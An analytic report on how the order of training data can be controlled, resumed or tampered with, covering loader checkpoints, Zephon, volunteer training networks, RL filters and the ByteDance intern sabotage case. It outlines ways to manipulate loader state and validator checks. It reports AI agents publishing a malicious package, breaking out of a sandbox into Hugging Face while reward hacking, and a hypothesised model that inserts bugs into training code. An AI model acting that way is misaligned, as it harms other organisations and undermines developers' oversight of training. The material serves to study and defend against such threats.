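Restarts are routine in large runs. Böther and colleagues cite a projection that a job on 16,000 GPUs will fail every 1.8 hours on average, or about 400 times in 30 days. After each failure, training resumes from the latest checkpoint, and the loader should resume from the point in the data that matches that checkpoint.

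PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* documents a loader that can save its position. By default, the loader records how many batches it has delivered and, after a restart, moves the sampler forward by that number. A sampler can also save its own state. The one in PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader Tutorial* saves its position and the state of its random number generator, so it doesn't have to repeat the earlier draws after a restart.

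The loader has to count the batches it has delivered, not the ones it has read. With eight worker processes and PyTorch's default settings, each rank's loader may be 16 batches ahead of the model. If a checkpoint recorded the reading position, a run with 64 ranks and 7 examples in each rank's batch could skip up to 7,168 examples at every restart.

A streaming dataset also needs the same number of workers before and after the restart, because changing the number can change which examples share a batch, even with the same seed. The tutorial's example shuffles the numbers 0 to 11 with a fixed seed and groups them in pairs. Without worker processes, the last three batches are (2, 10), (3, 1) and (11, 6). With two workers, which take alternate numbers and build their own batches, the last three are (4, 10), (3, 11) and (1, 6).

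Some recovery methods lose data by design. PyTorch's *Data* describes a sampler for torchft, a library that lets training continue when some machines fail. The documentation calls the sampler "inherently lossy" and recommends saving each group's loader state often to avoid duplicate batches.

### Restarting on a different number of GPUs

A training job may lose GPUs to a failure or to a more urgent job. The model can be moved to the remaining GPUs, and PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) explains how to save it from one arrangement of machines and load it into another. PyTorch's loader state is harder to move, because the library combines it across the workers of one rank but not across ranks.

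With the distributed sampler, changing the number of GPUs doesn't have to change the order. Each global batch is a consecutive stretch of the shuffled list, so 64 ranks with 7 examples each and 32 ranks with 14 each produce the same global batches, apart from the padding at the end. But engineers often keep the local batch at 7 and have each of the 32 ranks process two local batches per update, so the batch count saved before the restart refers to the wrong position in the list.

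Suppose the original run on 64 ranks stopped after 1,000 updates and 448,000 examples. The table shows what happens if engineers load the count of 1,000 on every rank of the new run and keep local batches of 7.

| New run | Examples passed over at restart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 ranks | 448,000 | Training continues correctly |
| 32 ranks, two local batches per update | 224,000 | The model repeats 224,000 examples |
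| 128 ranks, one local batch per update | 896,000 | The model misses 448,000 examples |

KempnerForge, a training library from Harvard's Kempner Institute, has similar limits. It resumes a run by dropping the used part of the shuffled list, which its documentation describes as reliable only if the mixture weights and the number of ranks are the same as when the run stopped. Changing the mixture between saving and loading shifts the list, so the loader drops the wrong examples. In another example from the institute, a run moves from 16 to 64 GPUs at step 5,000 without manual work, but the global batch size quadruples.

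Operators may also change the position deliberately. After a sudden rise in the loss, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches around the spike, hoping to avoid it. With global batches of 448, skipping 400 updates leaves out 179,200 examples. Böther and colleagues argue that engineers should be able to inspect the examples behind a spike, which requires a loader that can reproduce them. An auditor would also need a record of the decision, because they couldn't tell a repair from tampering using only the list of examples.

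### Zephon's lanes

Packing makes restarts harder, because a simple count cannot restore the pieces left over from earlier documents. Zephon, the loader from Böther and colleagues, aims to keep the sequence of global batches the same when the number of GPUs changes, even for pipelines that pack data during training. MosaicML had already provided this property, called elastic determinism, for datasets in which the loader can jump to any example.

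Zephon divides the data into a fixed number of lanes. Each lane has its own list of examples, its own shuffling and its own half-filled sequences. Every global batch contains the same number of sequences from each lane. With four lanes and two GPUs, one GPU handles lanes 0 and 1 and the other handles lanes 2 and 3. With four GPUs, each handles one lane. Either way, the global batch consists of the next sequences from all four lanes.

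If each GPU holds a full copy of the model, the guarantee applies only to GPU counts that divide the number of lanes. A run with 64 lanes could move between 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. It would lose the guarantee at 48 GPUs, and it could not use more than 64 at all. The local batch size also has to divide each lane's contribution to the global batch.

The number of worker processes no longer affects the order either. For each processing step, a single thread decides how to group the data and numbers the pieces before sending them to the workers. The workers may finish in any order because Zephon sorts the results by number. Keeping the order and supporting checkpoints lowered the top loading speed by 16% for text and 22% for data with images, compared with a version that did neither.

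Packing also made it harder to resume from checkpoints. Böther and colleagues describe a packer that fills two sequences of length 10 with pieces of length 3. If one sequence is already half full at the start, the packer's output never realigns with that of a packer that started empty. A loader might therefore have to repeat all of the run's packing to restore the exact state.

Zephon avoids this by emptying the packer at fixed intervals. After a restart, it goes back to an interval boundary, repacks the examples, and discards the sequences the model has already received. The checkpoint needs to store only the locations of the examples still in progress, the position in the overall plan, and a marker for the last sequence delivered in each lane. In one test, the loader's checkpoint took up 2.61 MiB after 100 steps and 2.97 MiB after 10,000. Emptying the packer early wastes some sequence space,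 but less than 0.37 percentage points even at the shortest interval tested.

More lanes make recovery slower. With eight processes and 512 lanes, the first batch after a restart took 403 seconds to arrive, compared with 48.5 seconds at the basic setting.

Böther and colleagues tested whether the data order stayed the same when they resumed training a 1-billion-parameter text model on different numbers of GPUs. The SHA hashes of the global batches matched and the loss curves overlapped, whereas the loss curves from a standard loader diverged.

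They also trained the model on 20 billion tokens with 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, using two seeds. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the four GPU counts, averaged over the seeds. The last column is the smallest difference the researchers treat as meaningful.

| Test suite | Standard loader | Zephon | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM Core v1 | 0.922 | 0.061 | 0.2 |
| FineWeb | 0.555 | 0.007 | 0.15 |

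This experiment is useful evidence about language models, although nobody chose the orders to do harm. Accidental changes to the batches moved average scores by up to about a point, so if the developer used a standard loader, a hostile order that lowered scores by half a point could pass for ordinary variation. With Zephon, a gap of that size between two supposedly identical runs would stand out. However, two seeds are too few to estimate the normal range of variation well.

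Training on a different number of GPUs does not produce exactly the same model even when the batches match, because numbers are added in a different order and rounded differently. Elastic determinism also does not make an order safe, because if someone alters the plan, Zephon reproduces the altered order on any supported number of GPUs.

### Replaying or skipping data

Judging from how the loaders work, an attacker who can edit the saved loader state could probably make a model repeat or miss data. None of the work described here demonstrates such an attack, and its effect on a large model is unknown.

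The simplest attack changes one number. In Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.data.dataloader*, a count of delivered batches determines how far the loader skips ahead. The version of PyTorch's distributed sampler from OpenDILab, an open-source AI project, has a setting called `consumed_samples`, which is normally 0. Lowering such a number makes the model train on old examples again, and raising it makes the model miss examples it has not yet seen.

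The attacker would usually have to change the number for every rank. If only one rank skipped ahead, it would run out of examples before the others, and training might stall at the end of the epoch. A run that ends before it has used the whole dataset would not stall this way.

A saved generator state gives an attacker finer control than a saved counter. The sampler in PyTorch's tutorial picks each example with a separate random draw. Someone who can write the Mersenne Twister's 624 stored numbers directly could choose roughly the next 600 examples one by one, which seed search cannot do. This method does not work on PyTorch's distributed sampler, which creates a new generator from the seed and the epoch number each time it shuffles.

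With Zephon, the attacker could move the marker for the last delivered sequence. Moving it forward would make the loader discard sequences the model never received, and moving it back would make the loader deliver some sequences again. In the tests, each process had about 30,000 examples in progress, which limits how much data the attacker could affect by moving the marker alone. Changing the position in the overall plan would affect much more.

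Anyone who can rewrite an entire checkpoint can attack the model more directly by changing its parameters. Tampering with the loader state therefore matters most when the developer stores it separately from the parameters or verifies only the parameters. The loader state is also a small file, so an edit is easier to make and to overlook.

Forcing restarts is less useful to an attacker. If the model and the loader return to the same checkpoint, the model trains on some batches again, but the rollback has also erased the weight updates from the first pass. Apart from rounding, the final model is the same as it would have been without the restart, and the attacker has only wasted computing time.

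Restarts change what the model trains on when the model and the loader resume from different points. If a program saves the model but not the loader, each restart sends the loader back to the beginning of the epoch. An attacker who can crash machines could then make the model train on the early examples many times and never reach the late ones. A milder version could occur in a fault-tolerant system if a failed machine copies the current parameters from a healthy one but loads an older data position. If a training run already has hundreds of ordinary failures in a month, a few extra ones might go unnoticed.

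Someone who can take GPUs away from a run, for example by submitting a higher-priority job to the same cluster, could also change the data order if the loader lacks elastic determinism. They would have few orders to choose from, because each GPU count produces only one. If the run can restart on four different GPU counts, the attacker can choose among four orders at each restart.

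## Training services, volunteer networks and reinforcement learning

A company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service does not run the data loader, so it has to trust the provider with the data order. Developers who train on volunteers' machines face a similar problem, because strangers process the examples. In reinforcement learning, the order also depends on how long the model's attempts take and which ones pass a filter.

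### Fine-tuning services

In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains its own model on a customer's examples. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Gemini service, where the customer uploaded pairs of inputs and outputs and set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate. The service shuffled the examples before training, so their order in the uploaded file did not determine the training order. The study found that a customer could approximately infer the shuffled order from the losses the service reported. In April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate and set a minimum batch size of four.

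OpenAI's service also accepts a seed. A sample job record in OpenAI's documentation includes the seed and sets the epochs, batch size and learning rate to "auto", which leaves those choices to the provider. For DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the customer can instead set a batch size from 1 to 256. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, which documents a similar request on Azure, says the same seed and settings should produce the same result except in rare cases. If the customer gives no seed, the service generates one. Bump.sh's *Create fine-tuning job*, a copy of OpenAI's specification, lists the seed's range as 0 to 2,147,483,647.

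A seed gives customers less control on a training service than on their own machines. They cannot compute the order a seed produces without the provider's shuffling code, so seed search would take a paid training job for every trial. Repeating a job with the same seed also does not show that the provider actually shuffled the data, because if someone there had replaced the shuffle with a sort by loss, both jobs would use the sorted order.

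A customer could get around the shuffle if the service let them continue training a model they had already tuned. With 256 examples, a batch size of 256 and one epoch, a job makes a single update, and shuffling within that batch affects the result only through rounding. By running such jobs in sequence, the customer could choose every batch. A service that accepted one batch at a time would give the same control without the extra jobs.

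The provider's shuffle helps protect most customers. If a contractor puts poisoned examples at the end of the training file they supply, for example, the shuffle spreads them out. But the customer has no similar protection against the provider. Ganesh and colleagues found in experiments on census data that choosing the last batches of one epoch changed the gap in error rates between women and men. An employee with access to a fine-tuning service's loader could try the same on a customer's model, and the customer might not see it in the reported losses. Nobody appears to have tested this on a commercial service.

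OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. A forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Customers who then move to open models and their own training code will become responsible for the data order.

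### Seeds that workers cannot choose

In a volunteer network, the organisers choose the dataset and outsiders supply the computers. Many networks pay these volunteers, which gives them a reason to pick examples that are quick to process.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained with volunteers' help. The volunteers' machines, or workers, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on those answers. If workers could choose among the 285,000 problems, they might pick easy ones or reuse old answers. Each worker therefore had to draw its problems at random with the seed

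$$\text{seed} = \text{node address}\times\text{step}+\text{submissions so far in this step}$$

The node address is a number that identifies the worker. For example, a worker with the address 1,001 (real addresses are much longer) would use the seed 40,040 for its first submission in step 40 and 40,041 for its second. A trusted machine, the validator, repeats the draw from the seed and compares the problems. If they do not match, the network rejects the file and penalises and removes the worker.

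The rule prevents a worker from swapping an inconvenient problem for an easier one, because the validator knows which problems the worker should have used. It does not remove every choice:

- A worker can generate many addresses before joining and register a convenient one. If a submission contained 16 of the 285,000 problems, about one address in 17,800 would yield a particular problem in a given submission.
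- A worker can compute its next assignment in advance and take part only when it likes the problems.
- A worker can generate a hundred answers to an assigned problem and submit the ones it prefers.

These possibilities follow from the rules and are not reported attacks. INTELLECT-2 also checks the answers themselves. Workers submit compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, and validators recompute them to confirm that the right model processed the text. Validators also look for answers that stop too early and for signs that a smaller model chose the words. An answer that the correct model generated can pass all these checks even if the worker discarded 99 others.

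Issuing the seed after workers have joined makes it much harder for them to choose a convenient address. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a pretraining network called Psyche that takes this approach. Its coordinator is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Workers join and download the model, and then the coordinator provides a random seed that determines which data they train on.

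Psyche also appoints some machines as witnesses, which record whose results arrived. They use compact lists that occasionally show a missing result as present. These records show that a machine delivered something, but not which examples it used. To check the work, Nous Research gives the same data to more than one machine and compares the results.

Results from honest machines differ slightly because of rounding and small differences between their copies of the model, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A machine that replaced only a few examples might stay within it. Nous Research calls a practical implementation of verification "still an open problem" and warns that a loose tolerance could permit subtle, steady influence. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Psyche's first large run, a 40-billion-parameter model, admitted only approved participants, so the run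 is little evidence of how the design would cope with hostile ones.

A machine that stops responding can also affect the order, because Psyche removes it and the network trains on its share of the data later. Someone with several machines could delay several shares this way, though each machine would have to leave the run.

### Testing updates instead of examples

The Templar network checks the effect of training instead of comparing lists of examples. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. In each round, a participant's identity, the round number and a seed determine which data the participant must use. The participant trains on that data and submits a proposed parameter change, $\Delta$.

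The validator applies a scaled version of this change to its own copy of the model and measures how much the loss falls on a dataset $D$:

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta,D)=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta,D)$$

It does this once with the participant's assigned data and once with random data. Training usually improves a model more on the examples it has just used, so the assigned data should show the larger improvement. The validator keeps a running score:

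$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_{\text{assigned}}-\text{LossScore}_{\text{random}}\big)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the score starts at 0. If the loss falls by 0.020 on the assigned data and 0.015 on the random data, the score rises to 0.1. After ten such results in a row, it reaches 0.65. A participant who ignored the assignment would win about half the comparisons by luck, so their score would typically stay within about 0.23 of 0.

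A single comparison is weak evidence, and the validator could assess only five participants per round. It multiplies this score by a rating of how much each participant's changes improve the model on random data. The 15 participants with the best overall scores then contribute equally to the update, each with a weight of 6.7%. The network ignores changes that arrive outside a short time window.

The test cannot show that a participant used only the assigned data. Templar deliberately rewards participants who find ways to improve their contribution, including by processing more examples. The standard script used about 400,000 tokens per participant per round, or 120 billion over 20,000 rounds with 15 participants. The organisers did not control how much data each participant processed, so they could only estimate the total, at 100 to 200 billion tokens. Because of this uncertainty, nobody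 could reconstruct the full data order from the assignments.

A participant could also mix harmful examples with the assigned ones, and the validator might accept the resulting change if it still lowered the loss on both datasets. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour and that a single bad change can enter the model before the participant's score falls.

The same approach later supported a much larger run, Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with open participation. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the network used changes from 16.9 of them. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. The organisers expected each to have at least eight high-end GPUs, which made joining expensive.

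Covenant-72B gave participants more control over the order within a round. Each participant made 30 updates of 192 sequences each on their own machines before submitting one combined change, and the validator did not see the order of those 5,760 sequences. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the training method, states that rewards depend only on analysis of the submitted changes.

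A participant could therefore sort the 5,760 sequences by source or difficulty without repeating or omitting any. This order-only attack would affect one participant's contribution, which had an average weight of about 6%. The learning rate on the participants' machines never exceeded 0.00012, which also limits the order-dependent term over 30 updates. The effect is probably small, but nobody appears to have measured it.

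When fewer participants joined than planned, the developers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 updates so that the model could still reach the target number of tokens. People who join or leave a run can therefore change the learning rate applied to its data, even if they process every assigned example honestly.

Someone who wanted influence near the end of pretraining might not need to take part for long. The last stage used 14.2 billion tokens of selected data, which would take 20 participants about 21 hours at the usual pace of 20 minutes of computing plus 70 seconds of communication per round.

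The table compares the three networks.

| Network | How a machine gets its data | Main check on the data | What the machine's owner can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Seed from the address, step and number of submissions | A validator repeats the draw | The address, when to submit, which answers to submit |
| Psyche | Random seed from the coordinator | Duplicated work, still in development | Small substitutions, and delays by dropping out |
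| Templar | Seed, participant and round | Loss on assigned data compared with random data | Extra examples, and their order within a round |

Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a network that divides the model's layers among workers, with no central process driving the training. Workers at the first stage start batches from their assigned part of the data, so a worker that started them in a different order would change the order for all the later stages.

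### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users. Each client has its own set of local examples, as FedJAX's *Federated datasets* explains. The client's software sets the order in which it trains on these examples, and the client sends back a change to the model. The server selects which clients take part in each round.

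The server's choice of participants gives it coarse control over the data order. Suppose the server selects ten of 1,000 hospitals for each round. If it selects them at random, each hospital takes part about once every 100 rounds. A hostile operator could leave all the children's hospitals until the last rounds or select one hospital far more often than the rest. The operator cannot arrange individual patients' records, because the server never receives them.

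The server cannot repeat a client's training to check it because it receives only the resulting model update. A client can sort its records, use some twice or leave others out without the server seeing this. Clients also influence selection if they can choose when to be available. A hospital that connects only at the end of a run would contribute only late updates.

### Arrival order in reinforcement learning

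In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. It attempts tasks, a program called the environment scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can fix the order of the tasks in advance, but each training example doesn't exist until the model finishes an attempt.

A task selector usually chooses the tasks. ModelScope's code for one reinforcement-learning framework includes a selector that shuffles the tasks once per epoch, much like an ordinary sampler. Its selectors also have a function that receives feedback on earlier tasks. The sequential selector ignores that feedback, but in one that used it, earlier scores would influence which tasks come next.

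In INTELLECT-2, the order of the training data depends on how fast the workers are. Workers ask the network which training step still needs answers, then generate some and submit them. The training cluster reads each file after the validators accept it. The model's updated parameters took 14 minutes on average to reach the workers. Workers with better connections received them earlier and could start sooner, and having more powerful GPUs also helped workers finish sooner.

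Suppose one worker takes 4 minutes per submission and another takes 12. In 12 minutes, the fast worker submits three files and the slow one submits one, so three quarters of the examples come from the fast worker. Its seed determines which problems these are, while the number that enter the step depends on its speed. A worker can exploit this by submitting convenient assignments at once and holding others back.

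Long answers also arrive later. INTELLECT-2's prompts included a target number of thinking tokens. With targets of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the network had enough checked answers for a training step about 22 minutes after sending out the parameters. With targets of 2,000 to 10,000, it took about 29 minutes. If a trainer uses the first answers to arrive, short answers can displace long ones, and problems that need more thought can appear later or less often.

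The people who run an environment can cause similar delays. A programming task with slow tests produces examples later than one with quick tests, and the operator of a website that the model uses during a task can slow its responses on purpose. A short delay moves an example to a later batch, while a long one may remove it from training, because Prime Intellect's system usually rejects answers from outdated versions of the model. Its distribution servers keep the last five versions, and with steps of about 22 minutes, the oldest is less than two hours old.

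### Filters that decide which attempts count

A finished answer may still not be used in training. INTELLECT-2 uses a variant of GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

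If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group teaches the model almost nothing. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore keep collecting answers until they have a full batch with non-zero advantages. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

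| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that the group passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

The values are the same for equally small chances of success, so the filter also removes problems that are far too hard. As the model improves, the filter drops easy problems and admits harder ones. This creates a curriculum that nobody wrote down in advance, and an auditor cannot reconstruct it from the task selector's seed alone.

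Whoever reports the scores can influence this curriculum. In INTELLECT-2, the volunteers' machines ran the tests on the model's code, and validators checked, among other things, that the reported rewards fell within set limits. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong and a worker reports one as correct. If no other check catches the false score, the group passes the filter and training reinforces the wrong answer. A false score can also remove a useful group by making all its rewards equal. The first attack is more than an order-only attack because it also changes what the examples teach.

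Jaghouar and colleagues also tested a filter that runs before training. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each problem and kept the problems it solved between one and four times. The model's rewards barely improved during training on the unfiltered dataset but rose significantly on the filtered one. The result shows that selection can matter a great deal in ordinary training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order because the filter removed problems.

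### Stale data

Workers keep generating answers while the training cluster updates the model, so some answers come from an older version than the one in training. INTELLECT-2's main runs used answers from parameters at least two steps old. Each step used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, which the cluster split into eight batches of 512, updating the model after each batch. An answer could therefore be 16 or more updates behind the model.

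Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards followed the same path with delays of up to four steps as with no delay. This is reassuring about ordinary delays, but the test used a small model and short texts, and it did not examine what happens when someone delays only certain kinds of answer.

Old parameters did more harm in one of Templar's simulations. Lidin and colleagues had one participant pause for three rounds and then continue with an outdated copy of the model. The participant's contributions quickly became worse than those of the others, and its rating fell. In INTELLECT-2, an older model wrote the answers, which may still be good examples, but the cluster computed the gradients on the current model. Templar's delayed participant computed its changes on outdated parameters, so those changes may have pointed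 in the wrong direction.

The order within a step can also matter. GRPO divides the current probability of each word fragment by its probability at the start of the step. This ratio is 1 for the first of the eight batches, because the parameters have not changed yet, but it can be quite different for later batches. The standard method does not limit a high ratio when the answer has a negative advantage, so a fragment whose probability had risen from 0.2% to 10% would keep its full ratio of 50.

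Jaghouar and colleagues identified these ratios as a major cause of sudden jumps in the loss, which sometimes made the model collapse, particularly with larger models. They added an upper limit of 4, and training became much more stable. An attacker who could choose which answers went into the later batches might try to provoke such jumps. The limit would make that harder, but no experiment has tested an order chosen by an attacker in this setting.

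## Who has reached the training code in practice

People and AI agents have gained access to training code, software packages and dataset hosts, and could have used it to change the order of training data. Only one of the public cases discussed here includes an accusation that someone did. That case concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and the accused man disputes much of the allegation.

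### What ByteDance confirmed

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged ByteDance's AI training. According to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. The company called the rumoured scale of 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses "seriously exaggerated". It also denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

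ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to ByteDance, Tian tampered with code in a research project of its commercialisation technology team in June and July 2024 because he was angry about how the team shared its resources.

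The court in Beijing ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. This account comes from Bloomberg, which read the ruling, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. As reported, the court found that Tian broke his contract but did not establish which files he changed.

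### The accusation about the sampler

The claim about data order first appeared in October 2024, in an anonymous text on GitHub. Its writers claimed to be Tian's former colleagues and made an unverified accusation that he had altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch, including random seeds, optimisers and data loaders. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* translated part of the text and described the writers as people who claimed to be ex-coworkers.

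Two years later, former colleagues made a similar accusation under their own names. They published a long statement less than 13 hours after Tian gave his version of events on a podcast on October 12, 2026. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 counts five named witnesses in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026). 凤凰网, which looked into the witnesses' backgrounds, counts three, two of whom were joint first authors on Goku, a ByteDance video-generation model.

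The names make the accusation easier to check. But the witnesses worked on the projects that were harmed, so their statement does not independently confirm the 2024 text. Tian had not publicly responded to its details when the Chinese press reported on it.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A research project | One intern's programs, about five times | Several projects, including Goku and the image model LlamaGen |
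| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written by GPT at his request, that stopped or froze tasks | Changes to PyTorch and other training code |

Tian rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press often uses for the case. 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that Tian says he acted because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' programs and the team's leaders did not step in.

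虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives a detailed account of the colleagues' evidence and warns that it is one side's version. On July 30, 2024, an engineer examining a machine that kept failing during Goku's training found a modified copy of PyTorch's `DistributedSampler` on it. The modified code allegedly used the machine's clock, which differs slightly from one machine to the next, so the ranks no longer worked from the same shuffled list.

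According to the colleagues, the model then trained on some examples dozens of times and missed many others, and nobody could repeat a run. They say only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in to it. The next day, they say, the team found scripts in his personal directory that interfered with sampling, gradients and other parts of training.

### What the altered sampler would have done

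The effect of the alleged change can be calculated. If each rank in a run with several hundred ranks shuffled the dataset with its own seed, about 37% of the examples would not appear in one epoch, 37% would appear once and 26% would appear more than once. Only about one example in nine million would appear ten times or more. Dozens of repeats would therefore require many epochs or some additional fault.

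The effect also depends on how many machines had the modified file. The July 30 discovery concerned one machine. If one machine in a hundred had it, and all the machines had the same number of GPUs, the model would have missed only about 1% of the dataset in an epoch.

Either way, each rank would still have drawn its examples from a fair shuffle, so the order would have stayed random, much as in textbook SGD. On its own, this change would probably not have caused the sudden jumps in loss that Goku's engineers reported. Other scripts that 虎嗅网 lists could have caused them, including one that sometimes reversed the optimiser's updates and one that enlarged the gradients.

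The altered sampler would have done more damage to the investigation, because engineers could not have replayed the batches behind a jump in the loss if their order depended on the clock. From May to July 2024, according to the colleagues, Goku's runs began failing within two or three hours of each restart, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts day and night. When a few machines among hundreds misbehave, the cause may be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code.

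If the accusation is true, the person who changed the file could have made it sort the data instead. The case would then show that someone had the access needed to impose a hostile data order, though not that anyone did so. It is unrelated to the separate loader that ByteDance runs from order files.

The earliest alleged sabotage, in March 2024, affected the content of the training inputs rather than their order. LlamaGen ran on fewer than a hundred GPUs and used a language model to turn captions into numbers, which the team kept in a shared folder. Someone allegedly added noise to these numbers or to the language model (accounts differ), and the generated images badly degraded. Training recovered after the project's leader downloaded a fresh copy of the language model and locked its permissions. A file that sets the data order is open to the same kind of tampering if it is kept in a shared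 cache.

Tian's own account also implies some control over training. In 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), he contrasts his actions with those of the other intern, who had administrator rights, which suggests that Tian could stop a colleague's job without them. Forced restarts can change what a model trains on, although nobody has claimed that this happened to the jobs he stopped.

How the code got onto the machines is still unclear. Wu, in TechNode in 2024, relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern used a weakness connected with Hugging Face to insert code into shared models. The colleagues' later account focuses on altered library files. Lv, in *\[Fact Check\] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, quotes an industry insider who blamed poor separation of permissions, which would let people access code and machines they did not need for their work.

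### Malicious packages

An outsider can reach the same files through the software that engineers install. PyTorch's notice *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* describes the best-known example. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, relied on a package called torchtriton. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python software. For about five days, people who installed the nightly build on Linux with Python's usual installer also received the malicious package.

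The package collected information about the machine, copied files from the user's home directory, including the keys engineers use to log in to other machines, and sent all of it to an outside server. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The notice describes theft and mentions no change to training.

The malicious code nevertheless ran with the permissions of the person who installed it. If that person could edit the installed copy of PyTorch, as is common on a personal machine, the package could have changed the sampler in any run that used that copy. Stolen login keys might also have let the attacker into a training cluster.

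In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 put a malicious package on the same index, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that this happened in one of several misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The incident shows that an agent can get code onto other people's computers this way, but it is not evidence that anyone's training changed.

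### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who breaks into a dataset host can affect many training runs at once, because everyone who later downloads a changed shard gets the altered version. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the field. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

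METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified a main cause as reward hacking, which means raising the score on a task without doing the task as intended.

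Neither explanation gives the agents a reason to alter anyone's training data, and there appears to be no public evidence that they did. But motive alone can't rule it out. Users who downloaded a dataset before the attack can check by comparing their copy's hashes with those of the current version. This would reveal reordered examples as well as altered text, because moving an example within a file changes the file's hash. Users who first downloaded the dataset after the attack would need hashes from someone who had an earlier copy.

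An attacker with write access to a dataset host could influence the order of training data as much as a dishonest publisher could, mainly when people stream the files in sequence.

Similar incidents may never become public. Colville points out that no comprehensive US federal rule requires companies to disclose them publicly. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Technical papers from Chinese AI companies describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed, and some that crashed internal infrastructure. None of these papers describes an agent that escaped from a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in another organisation's systems.

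### AI agents that write training code

Developers give coding agents code to edit, so an agent can change it without breaking in. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure. It covers all kinds of code, so the share for data loaders could be higher or lower.

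Anthropic also writes on its Alignment Science Blog that Claude models generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents on the company's infrastructure and help assess new models. In the worst case the company considers, a model deliberately inserts bugs or designs flawed experiments, making the next generation of models less safe. A loader that mixes the data badly would be one such bug. Anthropic presents the worst case as a risk to assess, not as something that has happened.

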